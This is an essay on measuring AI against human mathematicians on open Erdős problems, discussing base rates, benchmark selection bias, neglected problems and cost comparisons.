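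For the 68 conjectures, though, 1% is probably too high. People tend to solve easy problems first, so the ones that remain are harder than average. Suppose Erdős had posed 1,000 problems 45 years ago, half of them easy, with a hazard rate of 3% a year, and half hard, with a rate of 0.1%. People would have solved about 392 by now, and the calculation above would give a hazard rate of 1.1%. But most of the easy problems would be solved, and the average rate for those still open would be only 0.7%. A batch of only hard problems would have a rate of 0.1%.

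Nobody knows how strong this effect is for the real problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say most of the 68 have received a lot of attention in the past few decades. Continued attention makes a solution more likely, but decades of failure are a sign that the known methods are not enough.

### A much higher rate from recent updates

According to a direct count in Quanta Magazine, 111 Erdős problems on Bloom's site moved from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, mostly before AI systems began solving them. That is about 67 a year, or about 10% of the 640 problems open at the first snapshot. This rate is ten times the estimate from the share solved.

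A rate of 10% can't have applied for long. If people had solved 10% of the open problems every year for 45 years, only about 11 of the 992 would still have been open in September 2025, instead of 640.

Part of the explanation is that some of the 111 solutions were years old and Bloom had only just learned of them. The site itself probably also prompted a burst of new solutions by showing mathematicians problems they had never heard of or had forgotten. Quanta Magazine quotes Bloom's hope that modern techniques "could clear up many of these more obscure problems" and leave a core of difficult ones. The 68 conjectures come from that core, so they should be solved at a much lower rate than 10% a year.

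The count of 111 is still a useful warning that when many people look at a list of neglected problems for the first time, they can solve them much faster than the historical average suggests. An AI score on such a list would need to be compared with a human base rate closer to 10% than to 1%.

### How the period changes the verdict

The expected number of human solutions can now be set beside Astra's two. If solutions arrive independently and people would be expected to find λ of them, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the probability of two or more as

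1 − *e*⁻ᵏ(1 + *k*), with *k* = λ

The probability is about 0.2% with 0.07 expected solutions and about 6% with 0.4. The figures differ only because mathematicians have two months in the first case and a year in the second.

The table shows the probability that people would solve at least two of the 68 over different periods.

| Period | At 0.6% a year | At 1% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
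| 3 days | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 months | 0.2% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 1 year | 6% | 15% | 99% |
| 5 years | 60% | 85% | Over 99% |

Three days is the longest Astra could work on any one conjecture, and Epoch AI could in principle have run all 68 attempts at once. Two months is roughly the time from the benchmark's publication on 1 September 2026 to the end of October. A year is a convenient unit with no special connection to the test.

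The right period depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up progress on these problems should compare the same stretch of calendar time, and on that comparison Astra is far ahead at the two lower rates. But calendar time is a poor measure of effort. Astra attempted all 68 problems, while perhaps nobody works seriously on most of them in a typical two months, so a low human count could mean that few people tried.

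A more natural comparison may be how long people would take to match Astra's score. To solve two of the 68, they would need about five years at a solve rate of 0.6% a year, three years at 1%, and less than four months at 10%.

The exact confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. If people solve 0.6% of the problems a year, they would reach the bottom of that range in seven months and the top in 18 years. "Five years of human progress" is a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty is this wide even if the human rate is exactly right.

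The human rate is only an estimate, and the high estimate has a large effect on the result. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the 10% rate applies to Bloom's list should put the chance of two human solutions in two months at 3% or more, even if they think the lower rates would make it almost impossible. Links between the conjectures also make two solutions more likely than the Poisson formula gives.

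### Who solved the 17

Epoch AI had counted 17 solved conjectures by 29 October 2026. The count includes the five that Astra solved in Epoch AI's own attempts and many from a collection of results that OpenAI published on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes those results to an internal model.

The list has no separate score for humans. Epoch AI counts a conjecture as solved whether or not AI was involved, and its category for solutions from outside the organisation includes both kinds. Since Astra solved five of the 17, people working without AI were the only solvers of at most 12. The actual number is probably much smaller, because OpenAI's results must account for many of those 12 unless they largely overlap with Astra's five.

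People working alone almost certainly didn't solve all 17. Even if they solved 10% of the conjectures a year, they would solve about 1.1 on average in two months, and the chance of their solving 17 or more would be less than one in 100 trillion.

Solving 17 of 68 problems corresponds to a hazard rate of about 180% a year counting from 1 September, or 120% counting from 1 August. A hazard rate can exceed 100% because it measures how fast problems are being solved. At 180% a year, about 84% of the open problems would be solved within 12 months. The two hazard rates are 200 to 300 times the Wikipedia estimate.

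These figures show that the conjectures were much easier to settle than the time they had stayed open suggested. Projecting the figures forward would be a mistake, because so many of the solutions came from a single release. The figures also don't measure how good any one model is, since they combine the successes of everyone who tried, with no common limit on spending.

### Why the human rate has become hard to observe

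Counting future human solutions to the remaining 51 conjectures would no longer measure what people can do without AI.

One reason is that some of the strongest human solvers have stopped. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" now that AI has started to solve them. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, has stepped away from the community around Bloom's site to focus on other work. A drop in the number of problems people solve therefore won't mean they have become worse at mathematics.

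Those who continue often use AI. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to the site, says that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", although he simplifies and extends the arguments himself. Work that people do themselves can also depend on ideas from AI. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The benchmark includes the version for whole numbers, which their result left open. It is unclear whether such a result should count towards a human solve rate.

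AI also solves some problems before people can. The Kaplan–Meier method can treat these problems as censored, like conjectures still open when a study ends, but it works only if they are no easier or harder than the problems that remain. This assumption probably doesn't hold, because AI is likely to solve the easier problems first.

For example, suppose a list has 20 easy problems, which people solve at 5% a year, and 80 hard ones, which they solve at 0.5%. Without AI, people would solve about 1.4 of the 100 in a year. If AI solved all the easy problems on the first day, people would solve only about 0.4 problems a year from the remaining 80. The measured human rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.5%, although people would be as capable as before. The AI would look better in comparison because it had already solved the problems people were most likely to solve.

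### Why database dates are not discovery dates

The history of Bloom's database records thousands of changes, but the dates show when someone updated an entry, which can be long after the discovery.

Problem 333 is an extreme example of how wrong the dates in the Erdős problems database can be. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The database had always been wrong to list the problem as open, and anyone who used its dates would have placed the solution 48 years too late.

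New results also take time to appear in the database. Willems shows no problems newly marked as resolved there from 1 to 17 October 2026, although OpenAI had published its large collection on 6 October and the month was one of the busiest in the history of these problems.

The totals can mislead too. Between the first snapshot and 17 October 2026, contributors marked 177 problems as resolved, but the number of open problems rose from 640 to 645 because the database gained 229 problems, most of them open. The share of solved problems rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, but about 2.5 percentage points of that rise came from 54 problems that were already solved when they were added.

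The 177 changes amount to about 14 a month, compared with 5.6 a month in 2024 and early 2025. Bloom added a comment section to the site in August 2025, which made it easier for people to work together and to point out old solutions. AI tools then also contributed, by searching the literature and by finding new proofs. The monthly totals do not separate these effects.

A better estimate of the human rate would start from a list of problems fixed well before AI became useful, such as those in one of Erdős's papers from the 1980s. Experts could pick the problems that looked hardest and most important at the time, without being told which were later solved, and then count the solutions published by the end of 2024. This would be slow, and experts would find it hard to forget how the problems turned out. But unlike the existing estimates, it would measure how often people working without AI solve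 problems chosen in roughly the way that Bloom chose his 68.

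## How the choice of problems shapes both scores

People had solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two. It is tempting to conclude that Astra is the better mathematician. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People solved none of the problems in the batch.
2. The machine solved some of them.
3. People and the machine had the same chance to score.
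4. Therefore the machine is better at solving such problems.

The two counts are correct, but the third premise is false because Bloom's list left out every problem that people had already solved. People would have scored zero whether they had solved 5% or 95% of all the problems Erdős posed, so that score is no evidence of how good they are at solving them.

The same thing can happen with two equally good solvers. Suppose a mathematician and a machine each have a 20% chance of solving any problem on a list of 1,000, independently of each other. The mathematician goes first and solves 200. If someone then turns the other 800 into a benchmark of open problems, the machine will solve about 160 of them, scoring about 20% to the mathematician's zero. The scores would be reversed if the machine had gone first.

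In reality, problems that are hard for one solver tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each solver has a 38% chance on half of the 1,000 problems and a 2% chance on the rest. The mathematician still solves 200, but 190 of them come from the easier half, so removing them lowers the machine's score from 20% to 16%. The machine still appears to beat an equally able mathematician by 16% to zero.

Bloom's rule also excluded some AI successes. Adamczewski and Bloom name three famous Erdős problems that AI had solved by then: problem 90 (the unit distance conjecture), problem 146 and problem 183. A similar list from a year earlier would probably have included all three, which would have given AI systems as a group three more solutions.

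### A test on which people score 100%

First Proof uses the opposite rule. It includes only problems that its contributors have already solved, so people score 100% by construction. In the example above, the equivalent benchmark would contain only the 200 problems that the mathematician solved. The equally good machine would score 20% on it if the problems were all alike, or 36% with the mix of easier and harder ones, and would seem much worse than the mathematician.

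*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages and tested four AI systems on them between 28 May and 1 June 2026, with a limit of 24 hours. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning that the referees found a solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this seven is the combined result of four systems. The best single system was ProofCouncil, a program that calls existing models many times and checks their work. Its developers report six solutions in *ProofCouncil* (2026), at a cost of about $350 per problem, though First Proof's later figures imply seven. Querying GPT-5.5 Pro once per problem cost only about $12 each time and solved four of the nine problems the developers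 analysed.

No mathematician took the test given to the AI models. Nature nevertheless reported that the models had not lived up to the skills of top mathematicians, and Scientific American ran the headline *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Seventeen contributors supplied problems from their own research that they had solved at their own pace, and problems they had failed to solve were not eligible. A specialist in random processes would probably have solved few of the problems from other fields in 24 hours.

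The organisers also screened out problems that AI models could already solve. They had contributors try each candidate problem on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems on the final list. The organisers reasonably wanted to avoid problems that a standard method or a published proof of a similar result would settle, but because of this screening, the score of seven out of ten probably understates how often AI could have solved short research problems in general.

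The third round, in October 2026, had ten new problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to First Proof (2026), and at least one of the five systems solved each problem. People still scored 100%, as they will in every round. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the scoring and the problems changed.

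Mathematicians score zero on a list of problems that are still unsolved and 100% on a list of problems they have already solved. An informative human score would need questions collected when researchers first ask them, before anyone knows which ones will be solved.

### Neglected and resistant problems

Astra solved two problems that no person had solved. How impressive this is depends on how hard people had tried. A *neglected* problem is one that few people have seriously attempted, and a *resistant* problem is one that remains unsolved after many serious attempts. Both count as human failures on a list of open problems.

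Terence Tao has warned that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. In *The Edge of Mathematics*, an interview about AI and research, he distinguished a small core of high-profile problems from a long tail of very obscure ones, and said that AI had been good at solving the easiest problems in the tail.

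Bloom has criticised the use of his own website as a benchmark for much the same reason. He and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the site popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

We therefore can't tell much about a problem's difficulty from its age unless we also know how much work people have done on it. Suppose half of all new problems are easy and half are hard, and each month of an expert's work has a 20% chance of solving an easy problem and a 0.2% chance of solving a hard one. A problem that has been open for 50 years but has had only two weeks of expert work still has a 47% chance of being easy, almost the same as when it was new. A problem that has been open for only ten years but has had two years of expert work has about a 0.5% chance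 of being easy.

Age matters for problems that people keep working on, because the easy ones leave the list first. For example, a list of 100 problems might have 60 that people solve at a rate of 5% a year and 40 that they solve at a rate of 0.2% a year.

| Age of the list | Easy problems still open | Hard problems still open | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 40 | 3.1% a year |
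| 20 years | 22 | 38 | 2.0% a year |
| 50 years | 5 | 36 | 0.8% a year |
| 100 years | Less than 1 | 33 | 0.3% a year |

The average rate falls by more than 90% over the century, although the problems have not become harder and the mathematicians have not become less able. If each problem's hazard rate is constant, the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the problems still open. It stops falling only when the remaining problems all have the same rate.

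This sorting doesn't work for neglected problems, which can stay on the list for decades even if they are easy. Suppose one expert seriously attempts a neglected problem every 40 years, with a 20% chance of solving it, while a resistant problem gets two attempts a year, each with a 0.25% chance of success. People solve both kinds at the same rate, 0.5% a year, so the problems' histories look alike.

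Suppose a machine is half as likely as an expert to succeed on any attempt, and it gets one attempt at each of 100 neglected problems and 100 resistant ones. It would solve about ten of the neglected problems, which would take people about 20 years. Its expected score on the resistant problems is an eighth of a problem, or three months of human progress. Measured in years of human progress, the machine looks superhuman on the neglected problems and weak on the resistant ones, even though its ability relative to an expert is the same on both.

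### When AI solves a resistant problem

Some of the problems that AI has solved had already received attention from mathematicians. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one that experts had worked on, always starting with what Tao called "a standard sequence of moves". A language model solved it differently, using a formula that was well known in related areas of mathematics. Problems 90, 146 and 183 had each been the subject of numerous papers.

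Problem 1, which Astra disproved in the run that went over budget, also had a long record of attempts, so a lack of attention can't explain why it stayed open. Erdős and Leo Moser had proved that the largest number in such a set must be at least a constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*, and Tom Bohman had found sets in which it was only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

A problem is harder to classify by difficulty once somebody has solved it, because a short proof makes it look easy. A mathematician who contributed to Epoch AI's Open Problems list notes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and learned this only when someone found a "surprisingly elegant and simple proof". Adamczewski and Bloom agree that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods. If a problem counts as easy whenever AI solves it, no result could show that AI can solve hard problems.

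Judging the problems before anyone attempts them with AI avoids this, and Bloom did roughly that by choosing his 68 in advance. He could still be wrong about some of them, but he didn't yet know which ones Astra would solve, so he couldn't have fitted his judgement to excuse or praise Astra's results.

### How much the score depends on the list

The 353 Erdős statements available in Lean in early 2026 were a much less selective set than Bloom's. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on all of them, and on the 492 integer-sequence conjectures that Adamczewski later reused as OEIS Open. The agent uses the model Gemini 3.1 Pro to write and revise draft proofs in Lean, and a specialised theorem prover to fill in missing steps.

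| Problems | System | Spending | Results published | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | About $10 per solution | May 2026 | 44 of 492 (9%) |
| OEIS conjectures | GPT-5.5 | Up to $50 per problem | Summer 2026 | 26% of 492 |
| OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to $50 per problem | Summer 2026 | 147 of 492 (30%) |
| Random subset of OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | Up to $200 per problem | Summer 2026 | 44 of 100 (44%) |
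| Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | A few hundred dollars per problem | May 2026 | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| Bloom's 68 conjectures | GPT-5.5 | Up to $300 per problem | September 2026 | 0 of 68 |
| Bloom's 68 conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | Up to $300 per problem | September 2026 | 0 of 68 |
| Bloom's 68 conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | Up to $300 per problem | September 2026 | 2 of 68 (3%) |

Most pairs of rows differ in several ways at once, so scores of 30% for Opus 4.8 and 3% for Astra don't show that Opus 4.8 is ten times as good. The useful comparisons are between one system's scores on different sets of problems. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the OEIS conjectures with up to $50 each and none of Bloom's with up to $300. AlphaProof Nexus's solve rate was about three and a half times as high on the OEIS conjectures as on the Erdős statements, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

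Comparing different systems on the same list of problems also helps. On the OEIS conjectures, Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, although Adamczewski gave it only a simple set of tools. Most of the gain probably came from the model, since Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, about three months after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts are not exactly comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed their 44 proofs by hand to confirm that the Lean statements were right and the results new, while Adamczewski took the statements as they were. When he rechecked the Opus 4.8 proofs with a second checking program, the total fell from 147 to 144.

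The OEIS conjectures were unusually well suited to AI because a model helped choose them. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and were good candidates for automated proof. They later dropped eight for technical reasons. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the final set. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references, which suggests few people had worked on them.

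The 353 Erdős statements were the ones that volunteers had already written in Lean, and nobody selected them for importance. They included separate parts of the same problem and variants of varying strength. The nine statements the agent solved came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of these problems as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remain open because the agent solved only some of their parts or a variant. The score of nine out of 353 therefore counts statements, and the number of Erdős problems the agent settled is closer to five.

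Six of the nine solved statements date from 1992 to 1996, the last years of Erdős's life. Mathematicians have had less time to work on these than on his older problems, so they may have been more neglected. Testing this would require comparing their ages with those of the 344 statements that the agent failed to solve. The agent also solved two parts of a problem from 1970, and several earlier papers had studied one of them.

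A benchmark designer can change a model's score widely by changing the mix of problems from lists like these. At the rates in the table, Claude Fable 5 would score about 22% on a list drawn equally from the OEIS conjectures and Bloom's, and 4% on a list with one OEIS conjecture for every ten of Bloom's. The human rate would change too. Mathematicians seem to solve neglected problems much faster once someone draws attention to them, as the burst of solutions on Bloom's site suggests. A human rate for Bloom's 68 problems would be a poor comparison for a model's score on OEIS Open, which has no human rate of its own.

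### Problems that were not really open

Some lists also contain problems that people have already solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

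The researchers, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke (2025), gave a more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They describe the work as locating published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. They also list ten more problems for which the model found noteworthy partial progress in existing papers. The search produced no new solutions to the first ten problems, but it was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved.

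A larger search two months later separated new solutions from old ones. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia checked its own answers, and mathematicians then reviewed those that passed.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
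|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Answer was technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Answer was correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Solution appeared to be new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Solution appeared to be new and settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The same run gives a solve rate from 0.3% to 9%, depending on what counts as a solution. The biggest drop after grading came from 50 answers that were correct only for a flawed or misread version of the question, which was often trivial. A proof in Lean would not have prevented this if the Lean statement had the same flaw.

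Of the 13 meaningful solutions, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of these in existing papers and apparently rediscovered the other three. One rediscovered solution had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question by Erdős. Another problem was a variant of a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection question. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine but fell as Feng and colleagues searched further. Quanta Magazine later gave the split as four new and nine old.

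People had already solved at least eight of the 700 problems in the batch, so the premise that they had solved none was false. Aletheia solved only five for the first time. Feng and colleagues thought it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago but hadn't thought them worth publishing.

Even a few problems mislabelled as open can account for most of a machine's successes, because people have already shown that these problems are solvable. Suppose 5% of a list is mislabelled, and a machine solves half of those problems but only 1% of the truly open ones. Then people will already have solved 72% of the problems it solves. Bloom's 68 conjectures are less likely to include mislabelled problems, since most have received a great deal of attention and experts would probably have noticed a published solution.

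Aletheia's results are also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems it solved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper on its own. At about the same time, Tao estimated that AI tools could solve only 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. That estimate was soon out of date too. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 solutions to problems on Bloom's harder list.

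### Why solving neglected problems still counts

One could reply that a machine adds something to mathematics when it solves an open problem, even if the problem was open only because nobody had found the time to solve it. Feng and colleagues argue similarly that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions Aletheia settled, but that experts have limited time. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes searching big lists for easy problems as "tedious and thankless" work that people don't want to do.

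Covering a long list of problems is also a real capability. Aletheia went through 700 problems in about a week. Opus 4.8 attempted 492 conjectures with at most $50 each, and its successful attempts cost about $10 on average. Even if every failure used the full $50, the whole run cost less than $19,000, or under $130 per solution. The estimate for Astra on Bloom's list was about $10,000 per solution. Someone who wants as many new theorems as possible would therefore get far more for their money from the neglected problems.

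The value of those theorems is less clear. Feng and colleagues compare some of Aletheia's new solutions to exercises for graduate students, although one, on problem 1051, led to a more general result and a research paper. Checking the answers can also cancel out much of the work saved. Of the 200 answers that mathematicians graded, 187 were wrong or missed the point of the question. The slowest step was finding out whether the correct answers were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem. Lean can do most of the proof checking, but not the literature search.

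I think a high score on neglected problems is good evidence that a model can cover many problems at low cost, but weak evidence that it can solve one that experts have tried and failed to solve.

Comparing models directly with people would cost less on OEIS conjectures than on Bloom's list, because a neglected problem may need only days of a specialist's time. Someone could draw a random sample of conjectures that no model had yet attempted and pay specialists to work on each for a fixed number of hours. If Feng and colleagues are right that experts can easily solve obscure problems, the specialists should solve many of them.

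## Comparing machines and people at equal effort

Paying specialists for a fixed number of hours is one way to give people and machines an equal chance. Other ways are to give both sides the same number of months or the same amount of money. These methods can produce sharply different results, because a machine tries every problem in a batch, while mathematicians may ignore most of them for months.

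Suppose mathematicians spend 80 hours on each of five of Bloom's 68 conjectures over two months, don't attempt the other 63, and solve one. Suppose also their time costs $100 an hour including overheads, or $200,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. The table compares this hypothetical record with Astra's two solutions.

| What both sides have equally | GPT-6 Astra | Mathematicians | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
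| Calendar time (two months) | 2 solutions | 1 solution | Astra |
| Working hours | 1 solution per 640 hours | 1 solution per 400 hours | Mathematicians |
| Money | $10,000 per solution | $40,000 per solution | Astra |

Astra's hours are an estimate. Across all the tests that Adamczewski and Bloom report, its 14 successful attempts took 287 hours and cost $4,566, or about $16 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts about 19 hours, well short of the 72-hour limit, and 68 attempts take about 1,280 hours in total.

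The mathematicians do worse than Astra by calendar time because nobody worked on 63 of the problems. They do better by working hours partly because they could pick the five problems that looked most promising, while Astra had to attempt the whole list. Calendar time is still the right basis for predicting who will solve the next few problems, and money for deciding what to fund. Working hours come closest to a fair basis for comparing ability, provided that people also have to attempt every problem.

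### Sixty-eight experts for 72 hours

Epoch AI lets a model work on a conjecture for up to 72 hours. Nobody has tried having the best-suited expert for each of the 68 conjectures work on it for that long, but the estimates that Epoch AI collected for its Open Problems list allow a rough calculation of how many they would solve.

Contributors' guesses of the full-time work needed for a 50% chance of success ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range is at least slightly informative.

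Call the time needed for a 50% chance the median, *M*. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, the chance that a problem is still unsolved halves every *M* hours. The chance of solving it within *t* hours is therefore

*p* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*M*)

If the median time to solve a problem is one year, or 2,000 hours, the chance of solving it in 72 hours is 1 − 2^(−72/2,000), or about 2.5%. Over 68 problems, that gives about 1.7 expected solutions. The table shows the results for other medians and for 19 hours, which is about how long Astra's $300 lasts.

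| Median time for the best expert | Chance per problem in 72 hours | Expected solutions in 72 hours | Expected solutions in 19 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 71% | 48 | 19 |
| 4 weeks | 27% | 18 | 5.4 |
| 3 months | 9.5% | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If the typical median is one year, the experts would have about an even chance of solving at least two problems in 72 hours, so they would roughly match Astra. If it is five years, the chance falls to about 5%. The experts and Astra have the same expected score when the median is about ten months.

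Astra's score is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Experts working for 72 hours would score within that interval if their median time to solve a problem were anywhere from three months to seven years. Most plausible medians are in that range, so we can't tell from the score whether Astra did better or worse than the experts would have.

### How far to trust the 72-hour estimate

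The estimates come from different problems. The Open Problems list mostly asks for concrete objects or algorithms, while Bloom's conjectures need proofs or disproofs. Bloom's problems may also be harder. Will Brian, a mathematician who contributed a problem about constructing hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) to the Open Problems list, guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He expected a solution to appear in a standard specialty journal, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. Bloom required a result worthy of a high-level journal, so the median time an expert would need for his problems seems more likely to be a year or more than a few months.

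Brian's problem is also a rare case with both an expert's estimate and repeated AI attempts. He guessed that the best expert would have a 10% to 26% chance of solving it in 72 hours. After GPT-5.4 Pro had found a solution, Epoch AI gave six other models four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and the other three models failed every time. The better models thus seem to have done at least as well as an expert would in 72 hours. But Epoch AI ran these tests because AI had already solved the problem, so the results are little evidence of how models would do on the rest of the list. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it considered it not notable enough.

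The expected number of solutions also depends heavily on the easiest problems in the batch. Suppose 60 of the 68 have a median of ten years and the other eight have a median of four weeks. In 72 hours, the 60 hard problems would yield about 0.15 solutions and the eight easy ones about 2.1. Someone who correctly estimated the typical median at ten years and applied it to all 68 problems would expect about 0.2 solutions instead of 2.3.

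Another weak point is the assumption that every hour is equally useful. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. An expert might need the first week to read earlier papers and find out what others had tried. That would leave 32 useful hours out of 72, and with a one-year median the expected number of solutions would fall from 1.7 to about 0.75. If preparation took two weeks, even the best experts would solve nothing in 72 hours.

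The best-suited experts might not need this preparation, because many of them have already worked on their problem. But they have probably tried their best ideas, so the next 72 hours may be less productive than the first 72.

The calendar-time rates offer a rough check on the medians. If mathematicians solve 1% of such problems a year, and the best expert's median solve time is one year of work, then each problem gets the equivalent of only 29 hours of that expert's time per year, or about five hours in two months. With a five-year median, the figure is 144 hours a year. Most of Bloom's problems have received a great deal of attention, so 29 hours seems low. If each problem gets 500 hours a year and mathematicians still solve only 1%, the median is about 17 years, and 68 experts working for 72 hours each would solve only about 0.1 problems. This probably underestimates the experts, since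 many of those 500 hours would come from people less suited to the problem.

### An hour of work is not the same thing on both sides

Astra can hand parts of a problem to helper agents, so one hour of its working time may include several agents working at once. It doesn't get tired, and it can read far more text in an hour than a person. On the Open Problems list, Epoch AI limits each model's output instead of its working time, allowing four attempts of up to one million tokens. This limit has no obvious human equivalent.

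People do some of their work outside working hours. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes mathematics as a conversation with "long silences when we don't know what to say". A mathematician may have an idea while walking home, months after putting a problem aside. An experiment that counts only hours at a desk would miss that time, and one that stops after 72 consecutive hours would leave no room for a break of months.

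The rules are unequal too. Astra had no internet access or recent papers, and it had to write its proofs in Lean. Experts would normally use current papers, ask colleagues for help and write in ordinary language. If the experts also had to produce Lean proofs within 72 hours, few would have time to solve anything, and the comparison would mostly measure how fast they could write code. Letting both sides write ordinary proofs and having referees judge them would be fairer, although it would cost more.

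### What the same money buys

Astra's run would have cost about $20,000 at the intended budget of $300 per problem. That would pay for 200 hours of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour, or about three hours per conjecture. If the median time to solve a conjecture is one year of work, a mathematician would be expected to solve about 0.07 of them in those 200 hours, compared with Astra's two.

The same model also gives the cost of a human solution. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the average time to a solution is *M*/0.693, or about 1.44 times the median. A one-year median therefore implies an average of 2,885 hours and about $290,000 per solution, and a five-year median implies $1.4 million. Sixty-eight experts working for 72 hours each would cost about $490,000.

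If the median time for an expert to solve a problem is one year, experts working for 72 hours would nearly match Astra's score, but at $100 an hour they would cost 29 times as much per solution. Even at $10 an hour, a human solution would cost about $29,000, compared with $10,000 for Astra. At $100 an hour, people would be cheaper than Astra only if the median were below 69 hours, or less than two working weeks. Astra's true cost per solution could be as high as $84,000, the top of the range implied by its confidence interval. In that case, people would be cheaper only if the median were under about three and a half months.

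These figures leave out several costs, the largest of which is probably developing the model. If training cost $1 billion and the model were used only for mathematics, it would have to solve about 3,600 such problems, at a saving of $280,000 each, to repay that cost. But a general-purpose model has many other uses, and the human figure also leaves out the cost of educating a mathematician. Both costs matter to someone deciding whether to build a model for mathematics, but someone deciding how to spend the next $20,000 can ignore them because the training has already happened.

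The price also leaves out the work of understanding the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom write that experts have not yet properly "digested" Astra's solutions, and that Bloom's informal explanations are placeholders until someone writes full papers. If this work took 200 hours per solution, it would add $20,000 and triple the price to $30,000, still about a tenth of the human cost at a one-year median.

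A human solution usually comes with more of the work that other mathematicians need to build on it. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts of results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems, using software that scored their wording. The AI accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and on links between fields, while the human papers gave more space to methods, limitations and questions for later research. Ding measured presentation, not mathematical quality, and most of the AI accounts came from a few sources. Still, producing a bare solution takes a different amount of effort from producing a paper that other mathematicians can build on.

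### Nate Silver's question

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of Astra had obtained on well-known problems. It estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer Zvi noted that this figure left out the cost of failed attempts and of developing the model. He also quoted the forecaster Nate Silver, who asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives to work on proofs.

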